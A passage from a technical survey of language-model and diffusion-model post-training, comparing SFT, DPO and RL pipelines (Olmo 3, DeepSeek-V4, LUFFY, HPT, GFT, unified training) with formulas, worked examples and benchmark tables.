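where $v_\theta$ is the current model's prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that made the image, and $r$ is a score from 0 to 1. An image of average quality among those for the same prompt has $r = 0.5$. The expression $2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta$ is the mirror image of the new prediction on the other side of the old one, and it plays the part of the implicit wrong-answer policy.

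In a one-number example, the old model predicts 1.0 and the generated image gives a target of 1.4. If the image is good ($r = 1$), the loss is lowest when the new model predicts 1.4. If it is bad ($r = 0$), the loss is lowest when the mirrored prediction is 1.4, so the new model should predict 0.6, moving away from the image. At $r = 0.5$, the best prediction is still 1.0. In general, the loss is lowest at $v_{\text{old}} + (2r-1)(v - v_{\text{old}})$. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) similarly describes DiffusionNFT as a reward-weighted regression plus a term that keeps the model near the old policy.

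Zheng and colleagues tested DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters. The model's score on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt, rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps. FlowGRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as FlowGRPO. The starting score of 0.24 exaggerates the gain because it was measured without guidance, a standard technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. With guidance, the model scored 0.63 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model does not need guidance, so it also needs less computation to generate images.

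Without the wrong-answer term, rewards collapsed almost immediately, although RFT, which also lacks this term, works well for language models. Training was also unstable when the newest model always generated the next images, so Zheng and colleagues used a slowly changing average of recent models to generate them.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also reports that methods that train on newly noised images, as DiffusionNFT does, are much faster than those that follow the sampling steps. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT's loss to train on a combination of several rewards.

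### π-StepNFT: robot control

Some robot models generate movements in the same way, by turning noise into an action over several steps. They take camera images and a written instruction, and usually learn from human demonstrations with SFT. *π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began by applying DiffusionNFT directly to such a model in a simulator, where the model's success rate stayed below 70%.

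They blamed a mismatch between exploration and training. Adding randomness to the steps lets the robot try more movements, but DiffusionNFT's loss looks only at the finished action and ignores the steps that led to it. π-StepNFT trains on one of those steps, picked at random. It makes two mirrored predictions of where the step should have gone, as DiffusionNFT does, and measures their errors $E^+$ and $E^-$ against where it actually went. The loss is

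$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,y\,(E^+ - E^-)/2}\right),$$

with $y = 1$ if the robot completed the task and $y = -1$ if it failed. For errors of 1 and 3, the loss is 0.31 after a success and 1.31 after a failure. After a success, training makes the new model's side of the pair fit the step better than its mirror image, and after a failure it does the reverse. The form is the same as DPO's classification loss, but the comparison is between two predictions for one step instead of two complete answers. It learned faster than a weighted squared error on the same steps and ended with a higher success rate.

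The table shows average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, for two robot models that had learned from only a few demonstrations. The method in the last row adds a value network to judge individual actions.

| Training | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.6 | 77.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| SFT, then PPO | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| SFT, then π-StepNFT | 92.0 | 94.0 |
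| SFT, then π-StepNFT with a value network | 93.9 | 96.0 |

π-StepNFT beat GRPO but not PPO. Its weakest results were on the longest tasks, where one success or failure at the end says little about any particular movement, and the value network helped most there.

PPO also did better on ManiSkill, another simulator, scoring 90.9% against π-StepNFT's 84.3% when the test conditions matched those in training. When Wang and colleagues changed the scene's appearance, π-StepNFT averaged 75.3%, ahead of two PPO versions at 66.2% and 69.8%. PPO kept its lead when the objects or their positions changed, so π-StepNFT's advantage seems specific to visual changes. The PPO and GRPO figures come from an earlier study that started from the same SFT models, and none of the tests used a physical robot.

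## Olmo 3: the methods applied one after another

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. Ai2 released the data, the code and a copy of the model from each stage, so readers can see what each one changed (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Ai2's releases of late 2026 have other purposes. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small base models, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a research agent with 4 billion parameters.

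### Scores after each stage

The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Think model's scores after each training stage, in order. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Stage | Data | Signal | AIME 2025 (%) | ZebraLogic (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | Demonstrations, mostly from other reasoning models | 66.2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
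| DPO | 200,000 pairs | A strong model's answer preferred to a weak model's | 70.7 | 74.5 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| RL, 750 steps | 105,000 prompts | Verifiers, plus a language model as judge for chat | 72.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| RL, 2,300 steps | Same prompts | Same | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 69.1 |

The base model has no row in the table because Ettinger and colleagues tested it under different conditions. The base model scored 43.8% on MATH and the SFT model scored 95.6%, but these scores are only roughly comparable.

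Most of the reasoning ability was present after SFT. The demonstrations came largely from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so this stage is distillation, the method DeepSeek used for its smaller models. A third of the examples came from one collection of maths problems, with up to 16 solutions per problem. For code and prompts with precise instructions, programs checked the answers and discarded the failures.

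DPO then improved reasoning, code and chat but slightly weakened instruction-following. RL raised instruction-following above where it was before DPO, but it also reversed DPO's gain in chat, and by the end of the longer run AlpacaEval 2 was back at its SFT level. These changes are mostly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, which was typically about 0.6 points on ZebraLogic, 0.9 on IF-Eval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. The fall in IF-Eval after DPO is less certain because Ettinger and colleagues also report a score of 82.3% for the DPO model.

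### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

For each DPO prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No person or judge compared the two, because the method assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better. Ettinger and colleagues filtered only the chosen answers, since mistakes in the rejected ones may be useful. This approach, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

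Neither answer in the DPO pair comes from the model being trained. In the maths example, DPO would use one solution from each Qwen model and none of the eight sampled answers. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended using pairs generated by the SFT model itself or, failing that, running SFT on the chosen answers before DPO.

Ettinger and colleagues compared that kind of SFT with DPO on the full pairs, using a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

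| Training of the 7B model | Average of ten benchmarks (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT stage only | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote them, averages 83.2% on the same benchmarks, far above the model in training, so the answers are unlikely to have been bad in themselves. Some of the drop may have come from a change of style between teachers. DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen one's, so habits shared by the two Qwen models that wrote them should largely cancel, leaving an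 update based mainly on their differences.

DPO also raised pass@k on AIME for every $k$ up to 32, the largest value tested, so it did more than make the model's existing solutions more reliable.

The development of Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, supports the emphasis on contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Ai2 first tried to improve an older method, in which GPT-4o judged answers from a pool of models, by switching the judge to GPT-4.1 and updating the pool. The results were no better than with the old dataset, and sometimes worse. Ettinger and colleagues thought the answers had become too similar in quality. They found it critical to include weak models in each pool and to use the worst answer as the rejected one.

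Strong models also write longer answers, so DPO on pairs that prefer those answers teaches a model to be wordy. For Instruct, Ai2 kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Adding more pairs did not always help, so Ai2 tuned the dataset's size.

### RL with mixed rewards

The RL stage uses GRPO with many of the later corrections. As in DAPO, it raises the upper clipping limit, averages the loss over tokens and removes groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Like Dr. GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it has no KL penalty.

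Before RL on the 7B model, Ai2 sampled eight answers to each prompt and removed the prompts that the model solved more than five times. The example question would stay because only two of its sampled answers were correct.

Verifiers supply the reward for mathematics, code and precise instructions. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts, Qwen3 32B scores each answer from 0 to 1. Training on instruction-following alone raised IF-Eval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. In a test on the 7B model, mixing in the other prompts prevented this trade-off. The mixture worked less well on the 32B model, whose AlpacaEval score fell throughout RL.

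Generating the answers took far more computing power than training on them. For the 32B model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 trained the policy. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. To avoid idle time, Ai2 updated the policy on the generating machines in the middle of an answer, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions of the policy. The training and generating software can also assign different probabilities to the same token. To correct for this, the loss for each token is multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a fixed cap.

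DPO took much less compute than RL. A full search over learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, while extending RL from 750 to 2,300 steps took 21 days on 224 GPUs. Scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped the RL run.

### RL without the DPO stage

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO was worth keeping by running 1,000 steps of RL on both the SFT and DPO versions of the 7B model.

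| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) | ZebraLogic (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 63.1 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 62.9 | 82.3 |

Using all three stages (SFT, DPO and RL) gave the best average. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after RL, but in these results the SFT model finished slightly ahead on ZebraLogic and IF-Eval. Those gaps are within the noise, and each figure comes from a single run.

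DPO gave RL a better starting point but not a larger gain. RL added 1.4 points to the DPO model's average and 1.8 to the SFT model's. The two versions ended with similar scores on tasks that RL targeted directly, and DPO's advantage lasted mainly where RL brought little improvement. The three-stage model also had extra information, because its DPO pairs contain answers from Qwen3 32B. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether contrastive training prepares a model for RL better than other ways of using a strong teacher.

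### Specialists and distillation in 2026

DeepSeek's next generation of models uses a different sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps SFT and GRPO, but uses them to train more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. It names no DPO stage. The earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 had then gone through a joint RL stage covering many fields, which DeepSeek-V4 replaces with on-policy distillation, in which one student model learns from all the specialists while writing its own answers. The loss is

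$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The student writes an answer, and a specialist gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Unlike SFT, this corrects the student on text it actually produces, and unlike a verifier's single mark, it gives a signal for every token.

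Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the specialist 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. One training method that takes little compute uses the log-ratio of the sampled token as its advantage, which is 1.10 for the first token, −1.61 for the second and 0 for the third, so the result depends heavily on which token the student samples. DeepSeek instead compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, which here gives a divergence of 0.585 whichever token is sampled. This makes training more stable but requires much more data from each specialist.

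DeepSeek also dropped the learned reward models that scored R1's answers for helpfulness and safety. For tasks that no program can check, the policy itself scores answers against written criteria, and RL trains it to write and score answers jointly.

Other developers use similar sequences. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, RL across several fields, the training of twelve specialists, and distillation into one model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, also combines SFT and RL with distillation from several teachers. Zhao and colleagues call this use of distillation "consolidation" because it is meant to preserve and transfer abilities between stages rather than to make a model smaller. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training specialists in five fields with RL, merging their weights, and then adding a round of SFT to close gaps found in testing.

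### When one stage undoes another

Developers train specialists partly to avoid interference between kinds of training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation largely avoids the performance losses that often follow merging weights or running RL on many fields at once. Consecutive training stages can also interfere with each other. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that this is unavoidable whichever comes first, and that developers should treat SFT and RL as a joint problem.

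Their first theorem assumes that SFT has matched the distribution of the demonstrations perfectly. RL with a KL penalty then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, as in the derivation of DPO. The log-likelihood of a demonstration $y^*$ changes by $r(x,y^*)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, so the average SFT loss rises by

$$C = \log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y^*}\big[r(x,y^*)\big].$$

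Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the demonstrations. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so $C$ cannot be negative.

Suppose only a quarter of the demonstrations for the maths question are correct, and the model has learned to match them. With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.43 and the SFT loss rises by $0.36 - 0.25 = 0.11$, while the pass rate rises from 0.25 to 0.48. The loss rises because the model now imitates the wrong demonstrations less. If all the demonstrations were correct, they would all earn the same reward, so $C$ would be zero.

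For SFT after RL, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a local maximum of the reward, that the reward falls by at least a fixed multiple of the KL divergence from that point, and that SFT moves the model by some minimum amount. These assumptions almost directly imply that SFT lowers the reward. The theorem does not cover models for which RL stopped before reaching a maximum, as it usually does in practice and did for Olmo 3.

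They tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B with CoLA, a set of 10,657 sentences that linguists have labeled grammatical or ungrammatical in their publications. When GRPO followed SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose abruptly and ended higher than the original model's. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy fell to about 67%, below the original model's 69%. The drop in accuracy shows real harm, but the rise in loss is weaker evidence, because a higher SFT loss need not mean worse answers, as the InstructGPT experiments showed. The experiment also covers only one small model and one classification task.

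In larger systems, a later stage can preserve much of what an earlier one taught. SFT after RL improved R1's scores, although DeepSeek applied it to a fresh copy of the base model. In Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT lowered a reasoning score but preserved some benefit from earlier training. This SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used short answers without reasoning traces. At 32 billion parameters, the Think checkpoint scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, and the Instruct model scored 8.2% after its own SFT. DPO raised this to 23.3% and RL to 57.9%, so the later stages probably recovered ability that the short answers had hidden. The Think training still helped. In a test on a 7B model, starting from it raised the average score after Instruct SFT from 44.5% to 47.8%.

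The best model at the end of one stage may therefore not be the best starting point for the next. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for designing SFT with the later RL in mind. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 ran RL on two DPO models and waited until afterward to choose between them. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but gave better answers in informal tests.

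## Demonstrations and reinforcement learning in a single loss

GRPO provides no training signal on questions that the model never solves. SFT can still train the model on a textbook's solution, but this pulls the model towards text it would rarely write itself. A developer who runs SFT first and RL afterwards is no longer using the demonstrations when the model fails to solve a hard question during RL.

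Several methods therefore use demonstrations and scored samples in the same training run. LUFFY puts a demonstration among GRPO's sampled answers, SRFT adds a supervised loss to an RL loss, and HPT chooses between the two losses for each question. Unified training (October 2026) extends the idea to pretraining.

### One formula for both gradients

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the gradients of SFT and RL as a product of four parts:

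$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}} \cdot \hat A \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta.$$

The first part is a mask, equal to 1 or 0, that can switch off an update as PPO's clipping does. The second divides by a probability $\pi_{\text{den}}$, which depends on where the answer came from. Lv and colleagues call it the "reference policy", but it is not the frozen reference model used in the KL penalty. The third part is the advantage. The fourth part, the gradient of the answer's probability, is the same in every method.

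Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the weight on the log-likelihood gradient is $\hat A\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{den}}$ wherever the mask is 1.

| Method | Mask | Denominator | Advantage | Weight on the log-likelihood gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | $\pi_\theta$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | PPO's clipping | $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Normalised within the group | $\rho \hat A$, or 0 if clipped |
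| RL on demonstrations | 1 | 1 | Normalised within a group that includes the demonstration | $\pi_\theta \hat A$ |

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.18 to 0.20 since sampling, and its answer has an advantage of 1.73. GRPO gives the token a weight of 1.92. If the token were instead in a demonstration with the same advantage, RL with a denominator of 1 would give it a weight of 0.35, and SFT would give it a weight of 1.

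### LUFFY: a demonstration inside the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which replaces one of the eight sampled answers in a GRPO group with a demonstration. The demonstrations were DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 45,000 maths problems, and all of the solutions had correct final answers. LUFFY computes the advantages as Dr. GRPO does.

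Suppose the textbook's solution replaces one of the six wrong answers to the maths question. Three of the eight answers are now correct, so the average reward is 0.375 and each correct answer, including the demonstration, has an advantage of 0.625. If the model's own seven answers were all wrong, the demonstration's advantage would be 0.875, and if all seven were correct, every advantage would be zero. The demonstration therefore has the most influence on questions that the model fails.

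Computing an exact likelihood ratio for the demonstration requires R1's probability for every token. Ready-made datasets don't include these probabilities, and R1 splits text into tokens differently from the policy, so Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1. Each token's weight is then proportional to its probability under the policy, so the policy learns little from tokens it gives a low probability. In their first version, entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary RL, and early gains soon levelled off.

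They corrected this by replacing the ratio $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta + 0.1)$. The weight on the log-likelihood gradient becomes the advantage times $0.1\,\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta + 0.1)^2$. The table shows the weights for an advantage of 1.

| Token's probability | SFT | RL on demonstrations, uncorrected | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
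| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The correction makes the weight on a rare token about eight times as large, but it is still far below SFT's weight.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for SFT, 45.5% for RL alone and 48.2% for SFT followed by RL. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it scored about the same as RL alone, 57.8% against 57.3%. The benefit was clearest with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems, where the reward fell to zero under RL alone but rose steadily with LUFFY.

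### SRFT and HPT: setting the balance

SRFT, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch. It weights the two losses by the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, rather than directly by whether the model solved the question. Fu and colleagues reported an average of 53.2% on the same six benchmarks. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version because the official code was not public, and it averaged only 44.2%. This large gap makes it hard to know how well the method works.

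Lv and colleagues propose a simpler rule in hybrid post-training (HPT). The model samples eight answers to a question, and a verifier checks each one. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the model trains on the demonstration with SFT. Otherwise, it trains on its own answers with RL. They set the threshold at 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. A question with two correct answers out of eight would therefore lead to an RL update for Qwen and an SFT update for Llama.

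HPT averaged 52.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 46.5% for SFT followed by GRPO in the same experiments. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 18.2%, compared with 13.2% for LUFFY and 9.6% for GRPO. HPT also had the highest pass@1024 overall on three competition benchmarks, which suggests that the Qwen model learned solutions from the demonstrations that it would not have found by RL alone. The share of SFT updates fell during training as the model solved more questions. This drop came later for a smaller Qwen model.

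For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, doing more SFT by raising the threshold from 0 to 1/8 lowered the average from 41.9% to 38.7%. Replacing HPT's SFT updates with LUFFY's loss on demonstrations, which has a more elaborate off-policy correction, lowered it to 38.1%.

### Does a shared objective remove the conflict?

The four-part formula comes from a single objective,

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

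where $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $\mu \geq 0$. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient. Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict".

However, one can add any two objectives this way, even if they conflict, and the sum doesn't determine $\mu$. Suppose a quarter of the demonstrations for the maths question are correct. The pass rate $p$ that maximises $J_\mu$ then satisfies $p(1-p) = \mu\,(p - 0.25)$. It is 0.93 for $\mu = 0.1$, 0.50 for $\mu = 1$ and 0.27 for $\mu = 10$. If every demonstration is correct, a model that matches their distribution exactly maximises both terms for any $\mu$. But training stops long before the model matches it, so $\mu$ still affects how far each step moves the model towards the demonstrator's text.

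The balance between SFT and RL affected accuracy in experiments. When Yan and colleagues simply added an SFT loss to RL, the model averaged 40.1%, below both SFT alone and RL alone, even though every demonstration had a correct final answer. HPT chooses one loss or the other for each question instead of using a fixed balance, so it doesn't maximise $J_\mu$ for any single value of $\mu$.

### When SFT weakens later RL

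In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a conflict between SFT and RL even when one followed the other. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions, SFT followed by GRPO did worse than GRPO alone.

Like Jiang and colleagues, they treat SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly. This reward favours a single path to the answer, so the policy's entropy falls and its later samples become too similar for GRPO to learn much from comparing them. They also argue that $1/\pi_\theta$ becomes very large for tokens the policy gives low probability and makes the gradient explode.

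The first part of this explanation is more convincing than the second. SFT does not sample the demonstration from the policy, so the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ never appears as a separate multiplier in training, and the gradient on a token's logit stays bounded. But unlikely tokens still get much larger gradients than likely ones, and that may be enough to disrupt what the model already knows.

Group fine-tuning (GFT) trains on groups of eight answers: one demonstration, three solutions from a larger Qwen model and four from the model being trained. It normalises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does. If a token's probability is below a threshold, GFT multiplies its update by that probability. A threshold of about 0.7 worked best. At that threshold, a token with probability 0.1 gets a tenth of its usual weight, while one with probability 0.8 keeps all of it.

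| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.5 |
| SFT | 60.7 |
| GFT without the groups | 63.9 |
| GFT without the limit on rare tokens | 66.0 |
| GFT | 70.5 |

GRPO scored 66.0% on the same test. In a separate comparison on three maths benchmarks, the model averaged 45.6% when trained on groups of two demonstrations and six of its own answers, compared with 30.8% when trained only on its own answers and 24.8% when trained only on demonstrations.

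Yan and colleagues' LUFFY raises the weight of rare tokens to protect exploration, whereas Gan and colleagues' GFT lowers it for the same purpose. This is partly because LUFFY starts with weights close to zero and GFT starts with SFT's weight of 1.

SFT does not always weaken later RL. SFT followed by RL beat RL alone by 2.7 points in the LUFFY experiments and by 3.4 in the HPT experiments. Both used a larger model and R1's solutions as demonstrations. Even in Gan and colleagues' experiments, the best sequence was SFT, then GFT, then GRPO. The harm they found probably depends on the model and the demonstrations.

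### A software error in the SFT baselines

The evidence for mixing SFT and RL became much weaker in April 2026, when *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found that software errors had lowered the performance of the SFT models used for comparison.

To save memory, training programs split a batch into small pieces and add up their gradients before each step. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, a bug in one memory-saving setting dropped every gradient except the first piece's. A second bug, in the program OpenRLHF, gave every piece the same weight regardless of length. If one piece had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each counted for half the loss instead of 10% and 90%.

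Limozin and colleagues corrected the errors one at a time and measured the SFT model's average score on six benchmarks, five in maths and one in general knowledge. Correcting the first error raised the average from 48.3% to 53.4%, and correcting both raised it to 54.0%. A model trained with a separate program that had neither error averaged 53.8%. They then compared the corrected models with the published results.

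| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six maths benchmarks (%) | Three other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, as reported with LUFFY | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then RL, as reported with LUFFY | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |

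Corrected SFT alone beat LUFFY in mathematics, and SFT followed by RL beat every mixed method. The version with 50 RL steps needed about 55% as much computation as LUFFY. SRFT kept its lead on the other benchmarks. SRFT's SFT baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers.

The gap was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for HPT, the best mixed method. After SFT, the model could solve about 60% of its RL training questions from the start. LUFFY's training reward started near zero and stayed low, so most of the model's own samples provided little training signal.

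These results undermine the claim that a mixed loss can replace a separate SFT stage. Mixing may still help after a proper SFT stage, but none of the papers tested this. The DeepSpeed error did not affect the mixed methods, which ran on other software. Early versions of that software contained the second error, which Limozin and colleagues corrected when they re-ran LUFFY. They could not confirm which software had produced the SFT baseline for HPT.

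### Unified training: one loss from pretraining to RL

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use one likelihood loss for the whole of training and change only the data. Their method, unified training, can mix ordinary text, demonstrations and the model's own answers in one batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i w_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}),$$

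where $w_i$ is the weight of text $i$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch, not counting prompts. Pretraining text and demonstrations have a weight of 1. Sampled answers have the weights of MaxRL, the likelihood-based form of RL: 1 divided by the pass rate if correct, and 0 if wrong. In the maths example, each of the two correct answers has a weight of 4, and the textbook's solution has a weight of 1.

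Training in separate stages is a special case in which each batch contains only one kind of data. The loss also works with REINFORCE's weights, but PPO and GRPO don't fit exactly because of their clipping and KL penalties. The loss never directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, but their tokens still count in $T$, so long wrong answers make the whole update smaller.

Here the balance between demonstrations and reinforcement learning depends on the number of tokens from each, whereas InstructGPT's PPO-ptx used a separate coefficient for its likelihood term. If a batch has 1,000 demonstration tokens and 100,000 tokens of sampled answers, the average loss on the demonstrations has 0.01 times the weight of the average loss on the sampled answers. If the sampled answers double in length, that weight halves. The developer still has to set the balance, but does so through the data mixture.

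#### Logic puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model

The first experiments used a small model trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles. The solver of each puzzle must work out which floor each person lives on, given clues about their neighbours and friends. The RL questions combined clues in ways the solved puzzles did not.

Staged training used the solved puzzles in a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and RL. Unified training mixed them into the last fifth of pretraining and then into every RL update. Both used MaxRL for the same number of updates.

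Before RL, the staged model chosen for comparison solved 1.9% of test puzzles with eight or nine people, and the best unified model solved 1.3%. After RL, the staged model reached 24.5%, with a pass@16 of 73.5%, but the best unified models were more accurate. They also did better on puzzles with 10, 11 and 12 people. Neither method had trained on 12-person puzzles. However, Song and colleagues tried 25 unified mixtures and only six staged set-ups, so unified training had more chances to produce a high score.

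Staged training did better at some medium compute budgets when the test puzzles were the same size as those used in RL. Unified training did better at the smallest and largest budgets, and at almost every budget on the 12-person puzzles.

The staged models forgot far more than the unified ones. The loss on held-out ordinary text was 2.54 after pretraining alone and stayed there in the unified runs, but rose to 12.4 in the staged set-up with the best final accuracy. That is worse than guessing uniformly among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8. The staged set-up that forgot least had a loss of 4.1. These models trained only on puzzles for at least 510 million tokens, which makes forgetting much more likely than in a pipeline that keeps some general text in every stage.

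Song and colleagues also compared the shared loss with two separately averaged losses combined using a fixed coefficient. The shared loss gave the best final result on the smallest and largest puzzles. Separate losses often did better on puzzles with 10 or 11 people, though the best coefficient varied across mixtures.

#### Mathematics with a 0.76-billion-parameter model

The second set of experiments started from a larger model that had gone through ordinary pretraining and midtraining. RL used about 12,000 maths questions. In staged training, the model first trained on another 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and other material before RL, while unified training mixed the same material into RL. The table shows results after 12,000 RL updates. SciQ is a set of science questions, and the last column gives the change in loss on held-out midtraining text, where lower is better.

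| Training | Maths pass@1 (%) | Maths pass@32 (%) | Coding pass@1 (%) | SciQ (%) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Staged | 24.2 | 68.6 | 20.6 | 53.0 | +0.05 |
| Unified, no added text | 24.8 | 68.9 | 20.3 | 50.2 | +0.07 |
| Unified, 0.5% added text | 24.3 | 68.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | −0.09 |
| Unified, 5% added text | 23.9 | 69.7 | 15.9 | 65.1 | −0.15 |
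| Unified, 2% falling to 0 by halfway | 24.8 | 68.5 | 18.9 | 64.3 | −0.06 |

Mixing hardly changed mathematical accuracy. It improved science knowledge and retention, but staged training was clearly better at coding. Stopping the added text halfway through recovered some of the lost coding accuracy and kept most of the gain on SciQ. Removing the main code sources from the added text also raised coding accuracy, from 16.5% to 18.7% at a constant 0.5%, so a shortage of code did not cause the drop.

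A KL penalty did not reproduce these benefits. The strongest penalty tested, $\beta = 0.1$, substantially reduced mathematical accuracy. Every penalised model also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than every unified model with added text. InstructGPT's likelihood term had a similar advantage over a stronger KL penalty.

Song and colleagues then trained the maths models on programming problems with the same RL procedure and no added text. The unified models performed worse than the staged model at first but better by the end of training.

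| Earlier maths training | HumanEval+ pass@1 (%) | HumanEval+ pass@16 (%) | MBPP+ pass@1 (%) | MBPP+ pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 22.9 | 45.1 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Unified, 0.5% added text | 23.7 | 43.9 | 30.3 | 52.9 |
| Unified, 2% added text | 24.1 | 44.5 | 31.8 | 56.9 |
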